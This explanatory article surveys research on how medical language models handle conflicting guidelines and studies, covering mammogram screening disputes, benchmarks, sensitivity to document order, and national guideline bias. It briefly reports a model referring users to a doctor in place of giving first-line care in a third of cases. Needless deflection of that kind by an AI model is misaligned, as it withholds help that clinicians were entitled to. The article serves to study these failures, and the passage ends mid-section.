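# Training medical language models to flag conflicting sources and warn users

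## Why do medical sources give different answers, and what would a warning look like?

A medical language model is a computer program that answers health questions in ordinary sentences. Its answers draw on textbooks, research papers and official guidelines, which often disagree. A source conflict occurs when two or more medical sources answer the same question in ways that nobody could follow together. If the model gives one confident answer, the person who has to act on that answer can't see the conflict. Researchers have begun to train models to give a conflict warning instead, which explains what the disagreement is, who holds each view and why, and how the disagreement affects the decision.

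### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. Its stored knowledge is whatever it can then state without consulting a document. The training text contains both outdated and current advice, often with nothing to show which replaced which.

Developers then train the model further on instruction data, which pairs requests with desired responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the content and style of those responses, so if every response gives one answer and never mentions a dispute, the model learns to do the same. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model saved before DPO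 began. A developer who wanted warnings could prefer a response that describes a dispute between guidelines and reject one that follows one guideline without mentioning the dispute.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives both to the model. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a RAG assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. A small model converts the question into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists stored for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents. The three closest passages go into the prompt, and a second model writes an answer that cites them. The assistant is a research prototype and has had no field test. RAG can give a model recent and local guidance it lacks, but it can also put two incompatible passages into the same prompt.

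### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts come from different medical theories. Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) is a medical system with its own diagnostic categories and herbal formulas, which physicians in China practise beside biomedicine. For a new fever with chills, Zhang Zhongjing's *Treatise on Cold Damage*, from about 200 CE, blames invading cold and prescribes warming herbs such as ephedra and cinnamon twig. Wu Jutong, writing in 1798, blamed warmth for many fevers and prescribed cooling herbs such as honeysuckle and forsythia. TCM practitioners today keep both kinds of formula and choose by the patient's signs, so inside TCM much of this conflict dissolves. A biomedical physician would look for a virus or a bacterium and has no test for "cold" or "warmth", so the two systems lack shared terms in which a study could settle the matter. (A Chinese herbal medicine dataset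 built to train conflict warnings has six subclasses of conflict.)

Sources can also conflict when they share a theory. Neergaard wrote in *When should you get a mammogram?* (2026) that choosing when to have routine mammograms is confusing because American health groups differ on the starting age and the interval. The US Preventive Services Task Force, in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024), advises a scan every two years from 40 to 74. The American College of Physicians, in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), leaves screening in the forties to individual choice. The American Cancer Society recommends routine yearly scans starting at 45, and the American College of Radiology urges them from 40.

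| Advice for women at average risk | 40–44 | 45–49 | 50–54 | 55–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | every 2 years | every 2 years | every 2 years | every 2 years |
| American College of Physicians | own choice; every 2 years if she wants it | own choice; every 2 years if she wants it | every 2 years | every 2 years |
| American Cancer Society | optional, yearly | yearly | yearly | every 2 years or yearly |
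| American College of Radiology | yearly | yearly | yearly | yearly |

The answers in the table differ even though the physicians' college worked partly from the same systematic reviews as the task force, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The two bodies weighed those reviews differently. The task force pointed to rising cancer rates among women in their forties and to computer models, which estimate that starting at 40 instead of 50 prevents 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. The college said in a news release, *New guidance from ACP* (2026), that the benefit at that age is uncertain and that false-positive results, needless treatment and radiation may outweigh it. The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging called the college's guidance "outdated and hyperbolic" and warned that it might contribute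 to thousands of additional deaths a year.

Guidelines also conflict because they change over time and differ between regions. In 2016 the task force left the decision to women in their forties, so training a model on both statements gives it two answers from the same body. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (Zadrozny and Garbayo, 2018) gives a regional example. The World Health Organization (WHO) once advised starting HIV drugs only when a patient's count of certain immune cells fell below 350, while American guidelines advised treating everyone with the infection. WHO later moved closer to the American position.

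A well-known reversal concerns blood sugar in intensive care. In 2001, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a Belgian surgical unit. Using insulin to hold glucose at 80–110 milligrams per decilitre reduced deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. But in 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial, with about 6,100 patients in several countries, found that 27.5% of patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% under a looser limit of 180. Guideline writers then dropped the tight target. A textbook from 2005 and one from 2015 can therefore give opposite instructions because each reflects the evidence available when it was written.

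The remaining group is practical constraints, which can make a generally sound recommendation wrong for the patient or the place. One model that Ren tested proposed the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced two-week-old baby with an infected umbilical cord. In jaundiced newborns, ceftriaxone can displace the pigment bilirubin and lead to brain damage. Other models flagged the answer as dangerous, but no clinician had reviewed their verdict. Supply and the law also matter. MAM-AI's instructions require the model to point out when a recommended treatment may be unavailable in Zanzibar and to offer another. The system's library also includes WHO guidance on abortion care, which covers services that many countries restrict.

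### The conflicts inside one library

Ren came upon source conflicts while testing whether models stay within their sources. Ren gave the models the best available guideline passages for 2,989 questions and had other models check the answers. Some apparent errors came from the guideline library itself. In 16 cases, two of the passages gave conflicting advice on the same question, so a checker could fault the model whichever one it followed. Ren verified each pair word for word against the originals. The library probably contains more conflicts, because the search covered only answers that a checker had already marked as faulty.

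One pair concerns emergency contraception. *A Book for Midwives*, a field manual from the publisher Hesperian, advises a woman to repeat the dose if she vomits within three hours. WHO's guidance sets the limit at two hours for the same type of pill. Another pair comes entirely from WHO. Its midwifery teaching modules start the active phase of labour, when the midwife begins to plot progress on a chart, at a cervical dilatation of 4 cm, while its *Labour Care Guide* starts it at 5 cm. In a third case, the WHO modules count a placenta as retained after one hour. Guidance from the British body NICE defines the third stage as prolonged, and turns to managing a retained placenta, after 30 minutes if staff manage the delivery actively and after 60 if they do not. Ren leaves it to clinicians to judge whether these differences matter in practice.

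### Contradiction, disagreement and missing evidence

Under either rule, a woman who vomits one hour after taking the pill should repeat the dose, and a woman who vomits after four hours need not. The rules conflict only if she vomits between two and three hours after taking it. *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements* (Zadrozny, Hematialam and Garbayo, 2017) calls this a disagreement, because some patients could follow both guidelines and others could not. It calls two guidelines contradictory if nobody could follow both.

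Formally, a recommendation is *p*(*a*, *o*), where *p* is the action, *a* its quantity and *o* the organisation behind it. The "meet" of two quantities, *a*₁ ∧ *a*₂, is whatever satisfies both. If the meet is empty (written ⊥), the recommendations contradict each other. If it exists but differs from *a*₁ or *a*₂, they only disagree. For example, the meet of "at least 20 minutes of exercise" and "at least 30 minutes" is "at least 30 minutes", so these two recommendations disagree. Zadrozny and colleagues take the meet of yearly and two-yearly mammograms to be empty, which makes those recommendations contradictory.

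That last step requires knowing why each interval was chosen. The two intervals conflict, even though a woman who goes every year has also gone at least once in every two, because the task force chose the longer one partly to spare women false-positive results. An extra scan, unlike ten more minutes of walking, can do harm. Software that compares only the numbers would miss this, which is one reason for a warning to include the reasoning behind each position.

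Research findings need different categories because they are not instructions for patients to follow. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 88,617 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. Evidence is compatible when the findings agree or complement one another. In an apparent conflict, the findings look opposed, but differences in patients, dose, place or study conditions explain why each holds in its own setting. In a substantive conflict, the findings oppose one another and the available sources do not reconcile them. For instance, some rat studies report that the heart hormone ANP stimulates the release of the kidney enzyme renin, while others report that ANP inhibits it. A difference in method makes a conflict apparent only if it explains the opposite results.

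The glucose trials show how that test works. Most of the Belgian patients were recovering from heart surgery, which might have explained why the results differed. But surgical patients in the larger trial did no better under tight control than the other patients, so the conflict looks substantive, and the later result is based on more patients. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, about half of all questions involve apparent conflicts and a tenth involve substantive ones. These shares do not describe medicine as a whole, because a language model assigned the labels and the team chose topics that had both positive and negative reports.

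Missing evidence is different from conflicting evidence but easy to mistake for it. No randomised trial of breast screening included women of 75 or older. Modelling studies suggest a benefit at that age, but an analysis of insurance records found none from 75 to 84. The US Preventive Services Task Force makes no recommendation for or against screening in this group. It is abstaining, which means declining to give an answer because the evidence, or a language model's own knowledge, does not support one.

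Guideline writers grade evidence to show how far a reader should trust it. Under GRADE, a system used widely around the world, randomised trials start as high-certainty evidence and observational studies as low-certainty. Assessors then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or inconsistent results. The task force uses letters that combine certainty with the size of the benefit. It gave mammograms from age 40 to 74 a B, for moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit, and screening after 74 an I, for insufficient evidence. AuntMinnie's *USPSTF finalizes breast cancer screening recommendations* explains that an I means a woman who is offered screening should understand the uncertainty. Grades help a reader compare studies or recommendations, but they do not resolve the conflict over women in their forties, because two careful committees used the same reviews and gave different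 advice.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a 42-year-old woman at average risk asks whether she should have a mammogram. The replies below are invented, but their facts come from the organizations above.

| Kind of answer | Reply |
|---|---|
| Confident single answer | Yes. Have a mammogram every two years, starting now. |
| Generic disclaimer | Everyone's health is different. Please consult a professional. |
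| Hedging | You could start now, at 45 or at 50, and go every year or every two years. |
| Conflict warning | American medical bodies disagree about women your age. The US Preventive Services Task Force advises a scan every two years from 40, because cancer in the forties has become more common and its models estimate about one more death prevented per 1,000 women. The American College of Physicians would have you decide with your doctor, because false-positive results and needless treatment may outweigh an uncertain benefit. Radiologists advise yearly scans; no randomised trial has directly compared yearly with two-yearly, and other studies favour two-yearly. If you would accept a possible false-positive result for a small gain in protection, starting now is reasonable. If not, you can wait and ask again later. This does not apply if you have had breast cancer, carry a BRCA mutation or had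 chest radiation when young. |

The confident answer contains nothing false. It gives the task force's advice, and a grader checking it against the task force's statement would mark it correct. But it doesn't tell the woman that another respected body would have left the choice to her. A hedged answer mentions the alternatives without saying which is better supported, so it leaves her about as unsure as she was before.

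A generic disclaimer is the same whatever the question, and it is least useful when the reader is a health professional. With its original instructions, MAM-AI's model sent the user to a doctor instead of giving first-line care in 32.7% of 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. After Ren rewrote the instructions, that share fell to 3.2%, and the answers included 28% of the key facts, up from 14%.

A warning matters most to patients when sources disagree over values. A woman should decide for herself how much worry she would accept for a small chance of avoiding a cancer death, and a model that picks a guideline makes that decision for her. The choice of guideline can also matter financially, since the task force's B grade expanded insurance coverage in the United States, according to NEJM Clinician.

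A clinician needs the warning for more immediate reasons. A midwife caring for a woman who is 4 cm dilated must either start the chart or wait, and she can choose sensibly only if she knows which document each threshold comes from, how old it is and whether her own hospital has a rule. A system could prefer the local or most recent protocol, show both passages with their origins, or flag the conflict and leave the decision to her. Ren considers the choice between these designs unsolved for any assistant that draws on many sources, and wants clinicians to confirm whatever designers choose.

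## What do language models do when medical sources conflict?

Researchers have mostly tested language models as released, without further training on source conflicts. In the largest of these tests, eight models misjudged about half of the conflicts. Most of the models rarely reached a conclusion, even after the researchers told them the type of conflict. In other tests, models chose a side based on the order of two documents or the country a guideline came from. Some recent models do better on conflicts for which a clinician has already decided the correct resolution.

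### A test built from opposing findings

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test, using the dataset of 88,617 questions that supplied the distinction between apparent and substantive conflicts. They started from iKraph, a knowledge graph (a database of links between things such as drugs, genes and diseases) that software has extracted from research papers. A link can be positive (a drug raises the activity of a gene) or negative (the drug lowers it). They looked for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that had links of both signs, with at least two papers behind each sign and an extraction score of at least 0.7. They took the abstracts of two papers per sign from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, removed duplicates, and wrote a question for each pair from a template, which gave 107,854 candidate questions.

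A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then read the abstracts and sorted the questions into four evidence states. The table gives an example of each, with the number of questions in the full dataset and in the smaller set that people reviewed.

| Evidence state | Example | Full dataset | Reviewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Interferon treatment can lower the white-cell count; adding the compound matrine reduces that risk. | 32,453 | 1,440 |
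| Apparent conflict | Oxidised LDL cholesterol increases the release of the protein cytochrome c in muscle cells of the aorta, but weakens its movement in monocytic cells. | 44,769 | 901 |
| Substantive conflict | Rat studies disagree on whether ANP stimulates or inhibits renin. | 8,890 | 780 |
| Insufficient evidence | The question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium. | 2,505 | 481 |

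Every question began with links of opposite sign, but more than a third turned out to be compatible. A link leaves out the dose, cell type and comparison, so two opposite links are weak evidence that the papers behind them disagree.

Each conflict also needed a reference answer. The model drafted one candidate answer per relevant abstract and marked which abstracts supported or opposed each candidate. A formula then ranked the candidates. Every candidate starts with a strength *w* of 0.5 and every abstract with about 0.65. If *z* is the total strength of the supporting abstracts minus that of the opposing ones, the candidate moves towards

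*T* = *w* + (1 − *w*)·*h*(*z*) − *w*·*h*(−*z*), where *h*(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)² / (1 + max(*x*, 0)²).

If two abstracts support a candidate answer and one opposes it, all at their starting strength, *z* is 0.65 and the candidate's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. With one abstract in support and two opposed, the score falls to about 0.35. The formula mostly favors the answer with more supporting abstracts, which is a crude way to weigh evidence, so Zhang and colleagues used it only to nominate answers for people to check.

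Two reviewers with knowledge of the field independently checked 5,000 questions. They judged whether the evidence state was right, whether the answer addressed the question, and whether the abstracts fully supported the answer. They agreed about 88% of the time on each point. Both approved 4,165 questions on all three points, and a language model then screened out more, leaving 3,602.

Reviewers kept only 52% of the proposed substantive conflicts, compared with 96% of the compatible questions. The conflict labels in the unreviewed dataset are therefore probably less reliable than the others, which matters to anyone training on it. The reviewers also dropped substantive conflicts unless one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example because a randomised trial contradicted preliminary findings, so the test mostly lacks evenly balanced disagreements, where a reader would most need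 a conflict warning.

### Recognising a conflict

Zhang and colleagues gave eight models three tasks. In the recognition task, a model reads the question and the abstracts and names the evidence state. In the answering behaviour task, it writes a short answer with sources, reasons and limitations. The answer passes if it responds to the evidence state as required, takes one position where the task requires one, keeps to the abstracts it cites, covers the important evidence on both sides and does not contradict itself. In the agreement task, the main conclusion of that answer must match the reference answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the answers, although it was also one of the eight models.

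On average, the eight models correctly classified 80.5% of questions with compatible evidence and 76.7% of those with insufficient evidence, but only 47.8% of those with apparent conflicts and 50.6% of those with substantive ones. They tended to understate conflict, calling 29.7% of apparent conflicts compatible and 34.9% of substantive conflicts apparent. Calling a substantive conflict apparent is the more worrying mistake for a patient or clinician, because it implies that the studies differ for a known reason when nobody has found one.

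Two similar but smaller tests use pairs of papers. BioConflict (Kirubakaran and Gagnier, 2026) has 250 pairs of abstracts. For each pair, a model must detect the contradiction, identify the conditions that differ between the studies and write a consensus summary. *BioDivergence* (2026) separates direct contradictions from findings that differ because of their context. Pairs are simpler than the questions from Zhang and colleagues, which usually come with four abstracts, some of them irrelevant.

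### Answering once the conflict is known

Models had less trouble recognizing conflicts than handling them. Zhang and colleagues ran every question in two settings. In the direct setting, the model received the question and the abstracts. In the assisted setting, it also received the correct evidence state and a rule for handling it. For a substantive conflict, the rule was to choose one preferred conclusion, give a reason based on the evidence, and report the opposing findings as limitations. Under this rule, the number of studies on each side was not a sufficient reason.

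With this help, answers to substantive conflicts passed the behaviour task 15.1% of the time, up from 5.0%. Agreement with the reference answer rose only slightly, from 12.9% to 13.8%. The next table shows each model's recognition score over all questions, followed by its results on substantive conflicts in the assisted setting.

| Model | Reasoning | Names the right evidence state | Matches the reference on substantive conflicts | Share of its failures with no preferred conclusion |
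|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 59% | 12% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | off | 62% | 4% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | no such mode | 50% | 7% | 81% |
| MedGemma-27B | no such mode | 57% | 11% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | unspecified | 62% | 10% | 74% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | default | 75% | 13% | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | off | 79% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | minimal | 78% | 34% | 32% |

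The last four models in the table matched the reference at least 91% of the time on the other three evidence states. They did well on apparent conflicts partly because Zhang and colleagues added the relevant condition, such as the type of cell, to the question, so the models no longer had to work out why the studies differed.

Misreading was not the main difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the 5,376 failed answers to substantive conflicts, it put only 1.5% down to misunderstood evidence. In 69% of them the model had stated no preferred conclusion, which usually meant that it had hedged. (Whether that is really a failure depends on what a good answer should do, which the next section takes up.)

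The two strongest models failed in a different way. In 42% of its failures, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not selected. For one question, the reference answer was that a variant of the gene *MTHFR* raises the risk of colorectal cancer, but Gemini answered that it lowers the risk and cited a meta-analysis among the abstracts. A meta-analysis pools many studies and usually carries more weight than a single study, so Gemini was not clearly wrong. Its agreement score of 34% therefore understates how often it gave a defensible answer.

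Pressing the models to choose also made some answers worse. On substantive conflicts, the share of answers whose claims were supported by the cited abstracts fell from 75% to 71%, and the share that stayed consistent fell from 67% to 61%. Some answers gave a made-up reason for the preference, and others retracted the conclusion under "limitations".

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first was a clearer wording of the prompt, which had originally forbidden "quality rankings". A model might have taken that as a ban on comparing studies at all. On 100 substantive conflicts, the new wording raised agreement from 6 answers to 9, which could easily be chance. The second remedy had the model extract a table of conditions and findings before it answered. This used 2.4 times as much text as a single-step prompt and did not help.

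The exact percentages depend on the grader. A second grader, Gemini 3.6 Flash, regraded 144 of the answers to substantive conflicts and passed 24% of them for agreement, compared with DeepSeek's 15%. But both graders found a wide gap between substantive conflicts and everything else.

The reasoning settings are a more serious limitation. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, but Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra and both Qwen models and kept it to the minimum for Gemini 3.6 Flash. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash did reason by default and still scored only 13%, so reasoning does not guarantee a high score. But extra reasoning might help models weigh a trial against a laboratory study, and these scores do not show how well the strongest current models perform when they reason at length.

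### When the order of the documents decides

A model that commits to an answer may do so for a bad reason. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, tested this with web pages like those a search engine might return. They took the pages and 130 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, from a series of public research competitions on medical misinformation. Assessors in the competitions had marked what each page claimed, and experts had set the correct answers from scientific evidence. The team paired pages that agreed with the evidence with pages that contradicted it, using no page twice. This gave 920 pairs covering 81 of the questions.

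Each model had to answer yes or no under five conditions, without writing out any reasoning, and the team read the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) repeated the test with six open-weight models, which anyone can download, of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They disabled reasoning mode in the two models that use it by default. The last column of the table shows the average for these six models, and the other columns come from *HealthContradict*.

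| Pages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B | GPT-4o | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 70.0% | 91.1% | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 37.8% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 59.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 54.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% | 71.4% |

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would beat several of these scores. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because the model has the same two pages in both. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the incorrect page came first. All six models that Han and colleagues tested were more accurate with the correct page first, by 11 points on average. Reversing the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The newest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, was the steadiest,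 with an accuracy gap of 2 points that could be chance. The largest model, Phi-4, had a gap of 19 points.

The models often gave no sign that would alert a user to a conflict between sources. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability that rounds to 100% when the correct page came first, but answered no with equal confidence when the order of the pages was reversed.

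These measurements vary between studies. Meditron3-8B scored the same in either order when Zhang, Bornet and colleagues tested it, but in the later test, changing the order lowered its score by 7 points. Llama-3.1-8B, given the correct page alone, scored 70% in one study and 83% in the other. Both studies used the same basic prompts, but Han and colleagues also put each prompt in the model's chat format, which may explain the difference. If so, the formatting changed the scores about as much as the order of the pages did.

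Han and colleagues also looked for a way to decide when a model should abstain. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence did not work when the prompt held only the incorrect page, because the answers that a model was most sure of were slightly less accurate than the rest. They therefore trained a small separate program to estimate *r*, the probability that an answer is both confident and wrong, and combined it with the model's confidence *c*:

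*s* = (1 − *α*)·*c* − *α*·*r*, with *α* = 0.5.

The system answers the questions with the highest *s* and abstains on the rest. When it answered about half of the questions, its accuracy was 10 points higher than with confidence alone if the incorrect page came first, and 20 points higher if the incorrect page was the only one.

Those gains may not carry over to a real assistant. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition, but a working system would have no way to identify the condition in which the only page it had found was wrong. The 920 pairs also share 81 questions, so a random split into training and test data would put most questions in both sets. The detector could then learn which questions a model tends to get wrong.

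In both studies, one page is right and the other is wrong, and the model can answer only "yes" or "no". The results show how easily a document can sway a model, but not whether the model would have mentioned the disagreement if it had been free to write a sentence.

### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

A single document in the prompt can also create a source conflict if it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. *HealthContradict* includes a mild version of this. When shown an incorrect page, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it had answered correctly without help, and Meditron3-8B did so for 32% of its own.

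In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) made the contradiction extreme. They began with 203 questions from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. They then had GPT-5-mini replace the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They removed three cases in which GPT-5-mini had refused, leaving 809 altered questions. For instance, a model might read a trial report in which patients with HIV did well on cocaine.

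The nine models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. They could always answer "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose it more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, so they had some knowledge that bowling balls do not treat disease. With the reports in the prompt, they answered largely as they did for the real treatments. No model refused a question. Prompting the models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference. Urging scepticism helped a little, but even then no model's "uncertain" rate was more than 13 percentage points higher, on average, than its rate for the real treatments. Larger models and models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

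The questions begin with wording such as "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the studies found has, strictly, answered correctly. The failure is that the answers seldom included any doubt about implausible findings. A pharmacist who read that a toxic dose of cocaine had helped patients would question the report before summarising it. This is a practical risk for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, because the answer can repeat errors from a bad document in the library. The models tested are older and mostly smaller than today's best, so the result needs repeating on newer ones.

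### When national guidelines differ

In the tests so far, the conflicting material was in the prompt. A model can also have several guidelines in its stored knowledge and pick one without mentioning the others. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 30 invented cases about when and how to scan the brain, head or spine. In each case, an American guideline conflicts with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. After a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a fast CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI.

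The team tested o3 from OpenAI, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China in March and April 2025, at their default settings. Of the three, only Mistral Large answers without reasoning first. When the prompt described a case without naming a guideline, each model gave the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When the cases were translated into French, each model still gave it in 24 to 26 of them.

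The researchers then told the models which guideline to follow. The models followed American guidelines in 77% to 87% of cases, but the others in only 30% to 37%. A French radiologist who asked for the French recommendation would therefore usually have received a different one presented as French. Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the dominance of American and English-language texts in the training data. That is plausible, particularly since the French and Chinese models behaved like the American one. However, the team could not check this because the developers keep their training data confidential.

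Attaching the guideline as a PDF solved most of the problem, with the models following non-American guidelines in 80% to 90% of cases. Web search was less dependable, bringing o3 to 80%, Mistral Large to 63% and DeepSeek R1 to 50%. The models could therefore apply a non-American guideline when given its text, and much of their difficulty lay in recalling it.

The prompts without a named guideline did not say where the patient was, so no single answer was correct for every reader. A useful reply would have asked which country the patient was in or mentioned that guidelines differ between countries. The reviewers recorded which guideline each reply matched, but not whether it did either of these things. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of guidelines that change over time, including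 ways to train models to handle it.

### Medical models compared with general ones

The evidence is mixed on whether extra medical training helps models handle conflicting sources. MedGemma-27B is a version of Google's Gemma-3-27B with further training on medical material. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it named the right evidence state 7 percentage points more often than Gemma did. It agreed with the reference on 81% of apparent conflicts, compared with 72% for Gemma, and on 11% of substantive conflicts, compared with 7%.

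Yet Qwen3.5-9B, a general model a third of MedGemma's size, did better overall, matching the reference on 70% of all questions in the assisted setting, compared with 64% for MedGemma. The gap was widest on questions with insufficient evidence, where the right response was to abstain. Qwen passed the behaviour task on 96% of these questions and MedGemma on 53%. Gemma passed on 56%, so the medical training had not fixed this weakness. Qwen3.5 is also a newer generation of model than Gemma 3, so the comparison is partly between older and newer models.

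Zhang, Bornet and colleagues compared three medical models with the general models they were built from. They concluded that medical training helps a model use a correct page and resist an incorrect one. All three medical models did use the correct page better than their base models, but they were less consistent in resisting the incorrect one. Given only the incorrect page, Meditron3-8B was 23 points more accurate than its base model, but Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B was 13 points less accurate than its own. The third pair, with 1 billion parameters each, scored below 40% in that condition, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

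The other studies also give no evidence that medical training reliably teaches a model to detect or weigh disagreements between sources. In the study by Mo and colleagues, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model that reasons before answering, showed no more suspicion of the altered trials than the other models did. Bazerbachi and colleagues later ran their brain-scan cases on MedGemma 1.5, a 4-billion-parameter model that Google released in January 2026. Without a named guideline, it gave the American recommendation in 19 of the 30 cases and the non-American one in none. Its 11 remaining answers matched neither. When asked in English to follow a named non-American guideline, it did so once in 30 attempts.

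### When one patient falls under two guidelines

The best evidence on recent strong models comes from dietetics. Guideline writers usually deal with one disease at a time, so a patient with two diseases may receive opposite advice. For instance, people with diabetes should eat whole grains and legumes, but these contain potassium and phosphorus, which people with kidney disease may need to limit. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 fictional cases in Turkish and English. Of these, 32 involved two conditions with conflicting dietary guidelines, 8 involved two conditions whose guidelines agree, 24 involved one condition and 12 involved three.

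Before the test, a dietitian reviewed the rules for setting each patient's targets and resolving each conflict. For a patient with obesity and kidney disease, the protein limit for kidney disease had to override the higher protein target for weight loss. The team turned the rules into checklists with 816 items, 60 of which were about resolving a conflict. A panel of language models marked the answers, and no model marked answers from a model by the same developer. The dietitian marked 300 of the same items without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 90% of them.

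In October 2026, nine models were asked to set daily targets, write a one-day meal plan and explain what needed attention. The prompt asked them to consider all diagnoses together but named no guideline. Six models fully resolved between 57% and 89% of the conflict items: GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest, and GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, resolved 5% in English and none in Turkish. Two small models adapted for Turkish resolved none in either language.

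Every model, even the strong ones, scored lower on the conflict items than on its checklist as a whole. A hospital that looked only at overall scores would miss this weakness, because cases with conflicting guidelines scored no worse in total than cases with one disease.

Language mattered mainly for the weaker models. Across all nine models, Turkish answers covered 2 percentage points less of the checklist than English ones, and the gap widened by almost 3 points when two guidelines conflicted. The five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no detectable difference between the languages in those cases.

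These scores are far higher than the 4% to 34% that Zhang and colleagues measured on substantive conflicts, but differences between the models explain only part of the gap. The dietitian's cases had a settled resolution that a well-informed model could recall or work out, whereas the abstracts had none, so the model had to assess which study deserved more trust. Göz and colleagues also used the "low" setting for every model with adjustable reasoning, so GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 might do better at a higher setting.

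A model could also score well without warning anyone. A meal plan that states the correct protein limit can get much of the credit on a conflict item without mentioning that another guideline recommends more. That may be enough for the dietitian who checks the plan, but a patient who has already been told to eat more protein to lose weight would not know why the new plan says the opposite.

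## What should a good answer say, and how is it scored?

Researchers disagree about how much of a conflict an answer should report, so an answer that lists two positions without choosing between them can pass one team's test and fail another's. In most cases, a good answer reports the dispute and says which side has stronger evidence. A fair test must include questions on which sources don't conflict, because otherwise a model that warned about everything would score well.

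### Four views of the right answer

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer from web search results, says that when opinions or research findings conflict, the model should describe the debate and summarise each viewpoint neutrally. This suits choices that depend on values, such as whether to have mammograms in one's forties. It also limits the harm when the order of the documents would affect which position a model chose, because the reader can see both.

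Zhang and colleagues want the model to commit to the better-supported conclusion and report the opposing findings as limitations. People usually ask a medical question because they have to do something, and a neutral list of findings leaves them to weigh the evidence themselves. Few of them can judge whether a randomised trial should outweigh a laboratory study. But committing makes sense only if one side has better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in highly contentious conflicts other conclusions can have some support too.

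Some conflicts disappear once the model knows one more fact, such as the patient's country, whether she is pregnant or what other drugs she takes. In *ConInstruct*, a test built from requests that contradict themselves, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say the most desirable response is to ask the user, because that leaves the user in control. Asking can also shorten the answer. A radiologist who says she works in France needs only the French protocol for a suspected stroke. But the delay could be dangerous for someone with crushing chest pain. If only two answers are possible, the model can give both without asking, for example one for patients who are pregnant and one for those who are not. Asking doesn't help with a substantive conflict, because the user has no fact that would settle it.

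A model can also pass the decision to a clinician, who can examine the patient, order tests and read the medical record. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) supports a moderate version of this, in which models help people understand when to seek care but also ask for missing context and explain uncertainty. Referral makes most sense when the decision depends on a fact the user can't supply, such as how well their kidneys are working. But a patient who doesn't know that guidelines differ may be treated according to whichever one the doctor follows, so a useful referral mentions the disagreement and suggests what to ask.

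### Matching the answer to the conflict

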